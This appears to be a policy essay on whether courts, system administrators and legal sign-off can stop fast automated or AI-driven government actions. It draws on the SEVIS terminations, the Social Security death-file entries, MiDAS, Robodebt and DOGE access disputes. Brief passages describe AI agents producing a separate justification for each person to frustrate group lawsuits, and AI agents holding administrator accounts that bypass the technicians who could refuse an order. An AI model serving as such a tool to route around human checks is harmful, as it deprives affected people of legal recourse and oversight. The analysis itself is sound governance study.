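A court can halt an order even if every official and AI agent is willing to carry it out. But a judge can't act until someone brings a case, and by then a computer may have carried out the order. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that fast, coordinated AI action could leave injured people with only after-the-fact remedies, which are harder to win against the US federal government and may be inadequate.

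### How an urgent case works in the United States

Suppose a US agency starts cancelling the disability benefits of 5,000 people. Anyone who sues needs standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. People whose payments have stopped clearly have standing, but those who only fear losing theirs must show that the threat is real and imminent, which is hard if the agency has announced nothing.

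The claimant can then ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days or hours and which usually lasts about two weeks. After hearing more evidence, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. Both are meant to preserve the status quo and prevent immediate harm that a later judgment could not repair. If a batch job has already run, however, the judge has to order the agency to restore the old records.

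In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains that before certifying a class, a judge must find that it is large (more than 40 members is generally enough) and that its members share a question with one answer for all of them. The people suing must have claims typical of the class and be able to protect the other members' interests. Certification can take hearings and evidence, though some judges have provisionally certified a class on the day they received the case. In 2025 the Supreme Court temporarily protected a group of Venezuelans from deportation before any court had certified them as a class, but lawyers disagree about whether judges can do the same in less extreme cases.

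The government can appeal an order blocking the action and ask a higher court for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. A stay matters more when the work is automated, because an agency that needs only an hour to act could finish before the appeal is decided.

### Whom an order protects after Trump v. CASA

Until June 2025, federal judges often blocked a policy for everyone in the country, including people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress had probably never given judges that power. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. A judge may still give "complete relief" to the people who sue, even if others benefit too. But if an automated system cuts off benefits to 5,000 people, and a judge can restore one claimant's benefit without protecting the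 other 4,999, an ordinary injunction may now cover only her.

The ruling left other routes open. Sohoni (2026) lists class actions, suits by states and associations, and universal remedies under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions.

Judges have kept using these routes, and have still issued nationwide injunctions where they thought complete relief required one. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 such injunctions in the first five months of Trump's second term, before the *CASA* ruling. A year after the ruling, 14 of them were still in effect, and courts had vacated five, only one partly because of *CASA*. Judges issued 16 new ones during that year. That is a much slower rate, but Trump was also signing fewer executive orders, and some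 plaintiffs had probably switched to other kinds of case.

A class action can block a policy within weeks, as the challenge to the citizenship order did. Lawyers filed it on 27 June 2025, the day of the *CASA* ruling, according to the ACLU of New Hampshire. On 10 July a judge provisionally certified a nationwide class of children and issued an injunction against the order (ACLU of New Jersey). He gave the government a week to appeal, so the injunction took effect on 17 July, as Just Security reported. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026).

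The injunction took effect 20 days after the suit was filed. That was soon enough because the president had published the order in advance and other courts had been blocking it since early 2025. The order's effects would also have arrived gradually, as children were born. Lawyers would have no advance notice of a secret change to existing records, and its effects would not be gradual.

### How many people does an action reach first?

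The number of people affected before a court intervenes is roughly the number affected each day multiplied by the days until the order, up to the total on the list. If an agency has a list of 5,000 people whose benefits it plans to cancel, ten officers who each handle ten files a day will cancel 100 benefits a day. A court order after 14 working days would stop them at 1,400 and protect the other 3,600 people. A batch job would cancel all 5,000 benefits on the first day, before the order could protect anyone.

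A faster court still helps after a batch job because people get their benefits back sooner. The table assumes that the judge's order protects everyone and restores every benefit at the end of the day it is issued.

| | Ten officers | Batch job |
|---|---|---|
| People affected, order after 14 working days | 1,400 | 5,000 |
| People affected, order after 7 working days | 700 | 5,000 |
| Total working days without benefit, order after 14 | 10,500 | 70,000 |
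| Total working days without benefit, order after 7 | 2,800 | 35,000 |

The delay before a court can intervene starts when the agency acts, so it includes the time people need to notice, find a lawyer and file. The slow system has another advantage, because the first 100 people to lose their benefits can warn the remaining 4,900, which they can't do when a batch job cuts off all 5,000 at once.

### The student records

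In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated the records of thousands of foreign students in SEVIS, the database that the government and universities use to track them. The office that runs SEVIS initiated about six terminations in 2024 and about 5,500 in the first months of 2025.

The check began in mid-March, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Visa and immigration policy*. ICE official Andre Watson told a judge that between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, took two to three weeks to run just under 1.3 million students through a national crime database in batches (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Typing in the names one at a time, at five minutes each, would have taken 20 people more than two and a half years.

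The search produced over 16,000 hits, which staff narrowed to about 6,400. They sent these names to the State Department in daily spreadsheets. One spreadsheet, with 735 names, went out at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. The State Department replied at 3:35 the next afternoon, and 15 minutes later an ICE division chief told staff to terminate everyone on it. The whole exchange took less than 23 hours, even though the list went through a second agency that looks like a clearance point. Watson said all the names his staff referred came back.

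The crime database includes missing people and people with no convictions. Akshar Patel, the student in that case, was on the list because of a dismissed reckless driving charge. Watson said his staff had examined each person's charge and its outcome. Judge Ana Reyes was unconvinced and said "there was no process". A lawyer for about 125 of the students said none of them had received notice beforehand.

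Mistaken identity caused few of the terminations. The search matched many students to the wrong person, but staff removed nearly all of these false matches before sending the names on, and the government later found only 23 they had missed. The main error was treating a hit as grounds for termination. A drop-down menu may have made this error worse. Patel's record listed the reason as "failure to maintain status", which, according to the government's website, allows no grace period before a student must leave. The government's lawyer conceded that this was the wrong option and guessed that staff chose it because it had a box for details.

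*Bushireddy v. Lyons*, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided in March 2026, shows how time passes before a court acts. ICE terminated Mansi Bushireddy's record on 4 April 2025 over a shoplifting charge that had been dismissed two years earlier. Her university told her the next day. She sued on 11 April, and on 21 April the judge ordered ICE to reactivate the record. Of the 17 days between the termination and the order, one passed before she knew, another six before she sued and another ten before the judge ruled.

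By late April, students had brought about 60 cases. On 25 April the government reactivated the records. In Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025), the immigration lawyer Charles Kuck said the government reversed course because it "got tired of losing."

In May a California judge, Jeffrey White, issued a nationwide injunction to stop the government from terminating the records again. According to Reason, he wrote that the terminations reflected an instinct to "move fast and break things". In August, after *CASA*, he suspended parts of the injunction but kept its nationwide scope. The injunction was still in effect a year after *CASA*, according to the Congressional Research Service.

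Courts reversed most of the damage to the records within about three weeks, but they did not prevent it. The process was so fast that a whole batch of students could lose their records before any of them could object. The terminations were unlawful regardless of their speed, since a dismissed charge would have been just as poor a reason if one careful official had relied on it.

The State Department had also revoked more than 3,000 student visas, and the American Institute of Physics reports that the department declined to restore them. Courts cannot review those revocations, so a slower process would not have let students challenge them in court. A student with an active record but no visa can stay in the country, but needs a new visa to return after leaving, even to visit a sick parent.

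### Living people in the death file

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records. The agency's internal watchdog found that the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, had directed this (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security had told the agency that these people's parole, temporary permission to be in the country, had ended.

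A White House official gave a different reason, telling Axios that the people were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records (*Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool*, 2025). According to a letter that Senator Warren's office published (2025), these people included children and people in their 70s and 80s.

The agency took the names off its death records in early June. On 23 June it began marking the same people's records with a new indicator for having no current immigration status. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a *New York Times* report that the agency had listed them as "unverified" in a system that banks use to check Social Security numbers. That listing could still cause them trouble with a bank.

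An error may also remain in copies of the file after Social Security corrects it. The Commerce Department sells the public version to other agencies and to private organisations such as banks and credit companies, according to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*. A credit company that has not updated its copy could still list a living person as dead.

Automation probably mattered less here than in the student case. Twenty clerks each entering 20 names a day could have listed all 6,231 people in about 16 working days, while the correction took about two months. Slower work could have let the first people affected warn the others, but only if they found out why their bank or employer had turned them away. The main problems were that the entries were false and that the agency replaced them with another mark against the same people.

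### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two differed. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or gave an answer the system treated as an admission, MiDAS could find fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

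The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in the late summer of 2015. It later reviewed about 40,000 of these findings and concluded that 85% were wrong. Of the findings that involved staff, 44% were wrong, which suggests that their involvement helped but was far from enough.

MiDAS made 40,000 fraud findings in about 22 months, or roughly 85 per working day, which is slower than the ten officers in the example. If a court had stopped it after 14 working days, it would have reached only about 1,200 people. But a union and several claimants did not bring the main federal case until April 2015, some 18 months after the system started. Someone who first learns of a fraud finding when a tax refund disappears may assume it is a personal mix-up and has little reason to suspect that thousands of others are affected.

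Remedies took even longer. In 2017 the state said it would refund about $21 million. In a separate class action, filed in September 2015, the parties litigated for years over whether people could claim damages from the state at all. The Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022 that they could, and the state settled for $20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS began. Michigan's experience is strong evidence that automated errors can go unnoticed and that compensation can come late, but weak evidence that the system acted too fast for courts to stop it.

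### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and became largely automated in 2016. The government used it to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave the government each person's annual income. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

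A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in total, then lose the job and correctly report no income in the second half. Averaging the total over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the system records A$500 of undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits.

Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. The automated scheme sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find old payslips. At that pace, if a court had taken 14 working days to issue an order, about 56,000 letters would have gone out by then, roughly fifty times the 1,100 or so discrepancies officials would have checked under the old system.

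The delay lasted years. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, began ruling against debts based on it. But his decisions applied only to the individual cases, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. An appeal would have risked a ruling that applied to everyone. The Congressional Research Service says the same danger exists in the United States after *CASA*, because a government that loses every individual case could decline to appeal and keep applying the policy to people who have not sued.

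In 2019 a recipient named Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule. A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, succeeded in November 2019, when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. It settled a class action later that year for a further A$112 million, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

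A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Automation made the scheme very large, but by the commission's account, officials and ministers kept it running for more than four years despite repeated warnings.

### What can a court put back?

A single court order can undo some harms to thousands of people, because an agency can reactivate a record, backdate it, cancel a debt or refund money. Other harms depend on what people did, or what happened to them, before the order.

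| Case | What a bulk correction could restore | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Student records | Active status, backdated to the termination | Missed study and work, or having left the country |
| Death file | An accurate entry in the agency's records | Refused jobs and bank services in the meantime |
| Michigan | Refunds and cancelled fraud findings | Bankruptcies and lost homes |
| Robodebt | Refunds and cancelled debts | Illness, distress and deaths |

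Even a backdated correction can be incomplete. In the students' case, White found that restoring the records could not undo the disruption to their education and jobs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. In Australia, two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. An earlier ruling might have prevented those deaths.

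Irreversible harm builds up each day people go without their income or status. Suppose that each working day without benefits carries a one in 1,000 chance of eviction. That figure is invented, and the real risk probably rises as savings run out. If a judge restores every benefit after 14 working days, the ten officers will still have caused about 10 evictions and the batch job about 70.

### Is a single mass action easier to challenge?

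Automation can also make it easier for people to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together for discrimination, because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion and no single answer could settle whether all of those decisions were unlawful. When one rule cancels 5,000 people's benefits, a court can judge the rule once, which it could not do if ten officers had each cancelled benefits for their own reasons. The Congressional Research Service cites a legal scholar who found that federal courts have "overwhelmingly favored class certification" in challenges to uniform policies.

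A uniform action is also easier to reverse. ICE restored thousands of student records within days of the first court orders, which would have been much harder if officials had decided each case separately on paper. The government also has more to lose, because, as The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* points out, a ruling against one automated component could taint years of enforcement that relied on it.

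This is a good reason not to assume that slow, scattered decisions are always safer. A thousand unfair decisions by a thousand caseworkers may never come to court. But the advantage depends on people knowing that the same rule harmed them all, which took a long time in Michigan. It may also shrink as governments move from fixed rules to AI agents. An agent can write a different justification for each person, as when officials used a chatbot to select grants for termination, and the government can then argue that each case needs its own hearing. ICE tried a version of this argument when Watson described a "case-by-case review".

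Easy reversal can also help a government avoid a ruling. Australia cancelled Masterton's debt, and in Bushireddy's case the US government argued that the judge had nothing left to decide because Bushireddy's record was active again. The judge disagreed, partly because ICE's new policy did not prevent it from terminating the record again on similar grounds. If the judge had accepted the argument, ICE could have responded to each lawsuit by restoring only that student's record. A compulsory waiting period before any mass action takes effect would make this tactic less useful, because a court could consider the rule before it was applied to anyone.

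## Can government technologists and system administrators still refuse?

A batch job can't cancel 5,000 people's benefits until someone gives it access to the records and someone starts it. A few technical employees can therefore hold up an order before it reaches a court. In 2025, US officials in or above such posts refused access, resigned, or reported what they had seen. None of them is known to have delayed the government by more than a few weeks.

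### What technical staff control

A system administrator is a technical employee whose account can change a system or grant others access to it. Large agencies usually divide these powers among several jobs.

| Job | What it controls | What a refusal could hold up |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Accounts and permissions | A newcomer's access to the system |
| Database owner | Who may search, copy or change the records | Exporting a file or matching it with another agency's |
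| Security officer | Approval of access and software, monitoring, incident reports | A connection that breaks security rules |
| Software engineer | Code and configuration | A new rule or exception |
| Operations engineer | Scheduled jobs, backups, shutdown | The overnight run that applies a rule |

Suppose the minister in the disability benefit example wants to cut the limit on time abroad from eight weeks to four. One engineer changes the value, another checks the change, a third releases it, and a scheduled job applies it overnight. Any of these engineers can ask for the order in writing or point out that the change will affect people in foreign hospitals. If a court later orders the agency to restore the old records, the agency can do so quickly only if someone kept a backup.

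Agencies keep the number of powerful accounts small because anyone who steals one gains all its powers. Daniel Berulis, a cloud engineer at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a small agency that handles disputes between workers, unions and employers, described how this worked in a sworn declaration published with Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). He had to give a reason and get approval each time he wanted special access to the board's Microsoft cloud, and the strongest role he could request lasted an hour at most. He compared that role to running a small company in part of a building, and a "tenant owner" account to owning the whole building, including the keys, the sign-in logs and the security cameras. The Daily Herald reported that only a small number of career officials typically control the Treasury's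 payment systems, which move more than $6 trillion a year.

Government technologists and system administrators are hard to replace quickly because they know things nobody has written down. An old payment system may depend on one job finishing before another starts, or on a correction for one agency's badly formatted files. In the opinion essay *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, Salvaggio (2025) warned that replacing civil servants with chatbots would destroy such knowledge and hand power to whoever maintained the new systems.

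But some orders take little of this knowledge to carry out. Someone with the right account can copy a database or shut a system down without understanding it well. It is much harder to stop payments to one group while everyone else's arrive on time. Experienced staff can therefore delay a selective change longer than a crude one.

### A week's delay at the Treasury

David Lebryk was the Treasury's most senior career official and oversaw the federal payment systems. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to foreign aid payments. Four days later, according to *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026) by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, the Treasury's chief of staff told senior officials to give DOGE access to the payment systems so that it could freeze the foreign aid agency's payments. Lebryk, then also acting secretary, declined, writing that he did not believe the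 Treasury had "the legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency." Tom Krause of DOGE pressed him again the next day.

A new secretary, Scott Bessent, took over within days. Bloomberg Law's *Overseer of Federal Payments System Leaves Treasury in Trump Era* (2025) reported that Lebryk announced his retirement on 31 January, after 36 years of federal service. The same day, after Lebryk's refusal had lasted a week, the Treasury gave a DOGE employee access to data in two of the main payment systems.

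*Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gives the dates of access. The employee could view, copy and print data in three systems, and had been able to read the source code of a fourth since 28 January. A system administrator also mistakenly let the employee create, change and delete data in the system that agencies use to submit payments. The requester had amended the request several times, and the last entry asked for "read/write" access. Staff corrected the mistake within a day, and GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed anything.

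The employee did break security rules by emailing an unencrypted list of foreign aid payments, covering more than 350 people, to DOGE staff at another agency. Officials discovered this only after the employee resigned on 6 February. A second DOGE employee had no account but could ask staff to open any payment system and show its contents. That employee also took on the duties of Lebryk's former post.

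A letter from two senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), says the Treasury's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported similar weaknesses in June 2026. The letter says the improper access lasted "over a year", but by GAO's dates it lasted about a week. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that the Treasury bureau that runs the systems had not implemented GAO's recommendations by September. GAO also looked at DOGE teams at four other agencies, but could not establish how much access the teams had because the agencies supplied incomplete information.

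### New leaders at Social Security and resignations at the Digital Service

In February 2025 the acting commissioner of Social Security, Michelle King, left after a dispute over DOGE's access to sensitive records. Trump replaced her with Leland Dudek, a lower-ranking official who had been helping DOGE. King could decide who saw the agency's records only while the president kept her in the job. Her objection delayed access by a few weeks at most.

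DOGE staff already had access by 20 March, when a federal judge ordered the agency to cut it off. The order lasted about 11 weeks, until the Supreme Court suspended it in June. The government later admitted in a court filing that DOGE staff had kept access to some data after the judge blocked it, according to OPB's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026).

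King's departure affected more than access, because Dudek had 6,231 living immigrants added to the death records that April. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) reports that DOGE members later took permanent jobs at the agency, including as its top technology officials. A technician who objected to a DOGE request might then have had to refuse their own boss. In June 2026, another former senior official alleged that the administration had discussed recording millions of living people as dead to press immigrants to leave (Bramwell, 2026, *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push*). The allegation concerns a proposal, and no finding has confirmed it.

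The US Digital Service was a White House team of engineers, designers and other specialists who helped agencies improve their software. Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service on his first day in office. On 25 February 2025, 21 of its staff resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or endanger the public's data. They could withhold their own work, but they did not control the systems DOGE wanted to enter, and DOGE had brought its own engineers. Their resignation drew attention to the dispute but did not measurably delay anything. It also removed 21 people who might have noticed what DOGE did next. The temporary DOGE organisation within the service expired on 4 July 2026 only because Trump's original order had set that date.

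### Daniel Berulis and the labor board

Berulis's account of events at the NLRB in March 2025 is still an allegation. According to his declaration, a manager passed on instructions to give DOGE staff tenant owner accounts, keep no records of creating them, and not resist DOGE or deny it access. Employees had suggested using the roles that auditors normally get, which do not allow changes, but this was not open to discussion.

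Berulis's permissions were too low to show which accounts DOGE used, so he looked for traces. He found that logs were missing, someone had switched off a monitoring tool, and about 10 gigabytes of data had left the network. He also found more than 20 login attempts from an address in Russia, with what seemed to be the correct password for a newly created account. An existing rule against foreign logins blocked them. If he is right, the rule stopped an intruder while staff were under orders not to interfere.

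Berulis told the board's chief information officer, who set up a group that improved monitoring and closed a connection exposed to the public internet. In late March the board's head of IT security decided to report the matter to the federal team that responds to security breaches. In early April, instructions came from above to drop the report. Berulis took his evidence to Congress on 14 April. His lawyers said that while they were preparing the disclosure, someone had taped a threatening note to his door, with drone photographs of him.

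Berulis's disclosure came too late to delay DOGE's engineers, who by his account had left after about a week. The board denied that DOGE had requested or received access and said its own investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). Eleven outside technical experts reviewed Berulis's account for the MPR News report. One of them, former FBI cybersecurity specialist Russ Handorf, called it alarming but said nobody could prove who was responsible without an investigation.

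The board's inspector general opened an investigation in May 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025). It was still open in July 2026, according to beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which summarises an article in *Wired*.

GAO's separate audit of the labor board, *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), found no sign that the two DOGE staff assigned there from 16 April to 25 July 2025 ever logged in, and they never collected their laptops. GAO left the events of March to the inspector general, so its finding neither supports nor contradicts Berulis. The board deleted the two accounts in August 2025, and GAO could not check what permissions they had carried. GAO does not explain why the accounts appear to have gone unused, but publicity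 may have discouraged the two staff, since their assignment began two days after Berulis went to Congress.

### Charles Borges and the Social Security database

In August 2025, lawyers for Charles Borges, the chief data officer at the Social Security Administration, sent Congress the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). Borges alleged that DOGE staff had put a copy of the Numident, the master file behind Social Security numbers, on a cloud server without following security procedures. The file covers more than 300 million people. He cited an agency assessment of the project as "high risk". According to a press account in the records of the U.S. Congress (2026), he did not say that anyone had broken into the copy or misused it.

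Despite his title, Borges could not veto the copying of the file. A senior technology official aligned with DOGE approved the June 2025 request to copy it, according to TechSpot. Borges made his disclosure about two months after the request, too late to delay the copying, and left the agency within days.

In September 2025 the Social Security Administration told the Senate it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to the Numident, according to the Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE* (2025). In the January 2026 court filing that OPB describes, the government admitted that DOGE staff had shared data on outside servers against the agency's rules, sent private records to colleagues elsewhere, and communicated with a political advocacy group about matching Social Security data with voter rolls. According to NCPSSM's *Social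 Security Administration whistleblower Chuck Borges on PBS NewsHour*, Borges said the filing confirmed two of his three claims but neither confirmed nor refuted the third, about the Numident.

The same month, a second whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had kept broad access to Social Security data after moving to a private company. The Social Security Administration's inspector general has been investigating. In November 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight was suing the agency for records on what DOGE did with the data, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database for every Social* (2026).

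### Can technical staff replace the old covert resistance?

Blocking a policy once took hundreds of reluctant clerks. In principle, one technician can now block it for everyone by refusing to run the system, provided nobody else will run it. René Carmille came close to this in wartime France, where he secretly delayed the processing of a census for almost three years. When Lebryk objected in writing, his superiors bypassed him within a week.

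Administrators are much more likely to block an order if all of them must agree to it than if one is enough. Suppose three administrators can each grant access to a system, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. If any one of them can grant access alone, the order fails only when all three refuse, a chance of 0.8%. If all three have to agree, the chance that at least one refuses is about 49%. Most computer systems require only one administrator, so that an agency doesn't lose access when an employee is ill. If one administrator refuses, a superior can therefore ask another or appoint a new one.

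Technical staff also find it harder to hide a refusal. At the Treasury, a request for access is a ticket that a supervisor approves and an administrator carries out. A lawyer can plausibly spend three weeks on a clause, but creating an account takes minutes, and everyone involved can see a ticket that is still open. If an administrator quietly removes a permission or disables a job, the audit log will usually record which account did it.

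Those logs can clearly show what a technician who resists did while recording very little about the people giving the orders. The DOGE employee who looked at Treasury systems over other people's shoulders left no log entries under his or her own name. An account with tenant owner powers can hide or delete logs, which is why the alleged instructions at the labor board matter.

Security rules give officials a better justification for delay, because enforcing them is part of their job. Treasury policy required the DOGE employee to sign the security rules before getting access, but the employee never did, because officials assumed that anyone with a laptop had already signed. The employee had only an interim security clearance, and the bureau's policy did not say whether a background investigation had to be finished before access was granted. If officials had insisted on the signature, the training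 and the full investigation, they might have delayed access for longer than Lebryk did. But they were under pressure not to, because Trump had ordered agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and systems.

AI coding tools weaken technicians' other source of power, their knowledge of the systems they run. A model that can read a large program, explain it and suggest changes lets a newcomer do work that once required years with the system. The model may still miss unwritten facts, such as which agency's files always arrive late, and a mistake in a payment system can cost millions of people their money. That risk gives experienced staff some bargaining power, but less against a leader who is willing to accept the damage. An agency that gives AI agents administrator accounts may not need to ask the technicians.

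Technical staff are more useful as witnesses. Berulis and Borges did not stop what they saw, but they told Congress about events that few other people could have detected. The effect of a disclosure depends on whether investigators can still obtain the evidence and on what happens to the person who makes it.

### Weaker protection for people who refuse

US law bars agencies from punishing employees for reporting suspected lawbreaking to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints of retaliation. Some of these bodies have become less independent or less active. Borges's lawyers addressed his disclosure to an acting special counsel, Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes mass firings and cancelled reports at inspector general offices.

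In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to make about 8,000 federal employees at-will, which means a manager can dismiss them without showing cause. According to *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026), agencies had one week to reclassify the employees, who lost most civil service protections. These employees are less than 0.4% of the civilian workforce, but there are about twice as many of them as political appointees, so the order roughly triples the number of people a president can easily remove.

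The effect on technical staff depends on which jobs agencies reclassified. A few hundred reclassified officials could matter a great deal if they approve access to the main databases, because the administrators below them would expect a replacement to approve whatever they refused. A ban on retaliation is also harder to enforce for at-will employees, since a manager can fire them without giving a reason that a court could test.

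### The risk of technicians who answer to nobody

A technician who can block an unlawful order can usually block a lawful one too. An administrator who protects claimants from a cruel benefit cut could also stop a newly elected government from raising the benefit, or keep an agency from obeying a court order to restore records. Voters did not choose this person, and most will never know who it is. GAO warned that the weak controls it found at the Treasury could also let system administrators misuse their access.

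It is also hard for a technician to know which orders are unlawful. The Supreme Court allowed DOGE to use Social Security's records while the case continued, so an administrator who had secretly kept DOGE out that summer would have been overriding a court as well as the president. Lebryk's kind of refusal carries less of this danger because he gave a legal reason in writing, and his superiors could answer it, overrule him or take the question to a judge.

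## Can procurement, data-sharing rules and sign-off hold up an order?

A system administrator who refuses an order has a stronger case if the law requires somebody else's approval first. In the United States, officials must approve the sharing of personal data between agencies, the security of new computer systems, payments of public money and software purchases. Lawyers usually also review the plan. Congress and earlier presidents created these checks mainly to prevent leaks, waste and corruption, but the checks can also delay an abusive order.

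### Sharing data between agencies

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without that person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception lets employees of the same agency see records they need for their work. Another allows disclosure for a "routine use", one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data. Agencies list their routine uses in system of records notices, which are public descriptions of what a database contains and who may see it. To add a routine use, an agency must publish it and allow 30 days for comments, usually after the White House budget office has reviewed it for about a month.

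A 1988 amendment requires two agencies to have a written matching agreement before they compare their databases by computer to check who qualifies for a benefit. A board of senior officials at each agency has to approve the agreement, and the agencies must notify Congress and the public at least 30 days before the matching starts. The agreement lasts up to 18 months, and the boards can extend it for another year.

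A US version of the disability benefit plan, which compares border records with benefit records, would need such an agreement. The same law normally requires the agency to verify the match independently, tell the claimant and allow time for a reply, often 30 days, before cutting a benefit. In the earlier example, a court took 14 working days to halt a cut affecting 5,000 people. With 30 days' notice, the court could have acted before anyone lost a payment.

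Leaders can get around these rules. If a board rejects an agreement, the agency can appeal to the director of the White House budget office, whom the president appoints. Matches for some criminal investigations and security checks need no agreement. The act also covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it generally did not protect the foreign students who lost their records or the living immigrants whom Social Security listed as dead.

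A simpler way to get data is to make the person who wants it an employee of the agency that holds it. The Social Security Administration treated DOGE staff as its own employees, so the case over their access depended largely on whether they needed the records for their work. The trial judge found that the government had not shown they did. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended her order restricting their access, with three justices dissenting. The ruling let the DOGE team use the records while the case continued, but did not finally decide whether the access was lawful. A final ruling against the access might come too late to recover any copies.

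### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025, the day the trial judge first cut off DOGE's access, President Trump signed a broader order on data sharing, *Executive Order 14243* (2025). It required agency heads to give designated officials prompt access to all unclassified records and systems so that those officials could look for waste, fraud and abuse. Within 30 days, agency heads had to withdraw or change internal guidance that hindered sharing and send the budget office a list of regulations, including system notices, that might need changing. Trump also demanded "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even data held by outside companies.

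The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the order as a way to stop waste and fraud. The aim is reasonable, since an agency that cannot see another's records may keep paying people who no longer qualify. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, objects that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy.

The order did not repeal the Privacy Act. Its main instructions apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so an official who insists on a matching agreement is still complying with it. But withdrawing guidance can matter a great deal, because it often specifies who must sign and what they must check. Without it, an official who refuses access has to defend a personal reading of the statute against an instruction from the president. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill *H.R. 6749* (2025), introduced in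 December, would write the order into statute, so a later president could not simply revoke it.

Tax records have stronger protection. The tax code makes them confidential, sets criminal penalties for unlawful disclosure and lets other agencies obtain them only for listed purposes. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on how immigration officers could request taxpayers' addresses for criminal investigations. The acting head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) resigned soon afterwards. That summer ICE requested the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied roughly 47,000.

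In November 2025 a federal judge blocked the IRS from sharing more data with ICE, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. The law required ICE to supply each person's name and address with its request, which suits an investigator asking about one suspect. ICE had sent a bulk file in which many addresses were missing or useless, and the IRS had matched it by computer. In a separate case in February 2026, an appeals court refused to block the agreement itself. The tax rules therefore gave more protection than the Privacy Act did at Social Security, but only after thousands of addresses had reached ICE.

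### Security and legal sign-off

Federal information security law and budget office rules bar federal agencies from starting to use a computer system until a senior official has reviewed its security and formally accepted the remaining risk. Agencies call this approval an authorisation to operate. The review often takes months.

Approval for classified work can take longer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the AI company Anthropic before clearing it for classified projects. In June 2025 the government also authorised Anthropic's model, Claude, for its most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud.

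An authorising official who dislikes a project can quietly hold it up by asking for another test or a fuller plan. But the official's job is to decide how much risk to accept, so a superior can press the official to accept more, or can reassign the decision to someone else. The review also concerns whether outsiders could break in or data could leak, so a well-protected system for cancelling an ethnic minority's benefits could pass.

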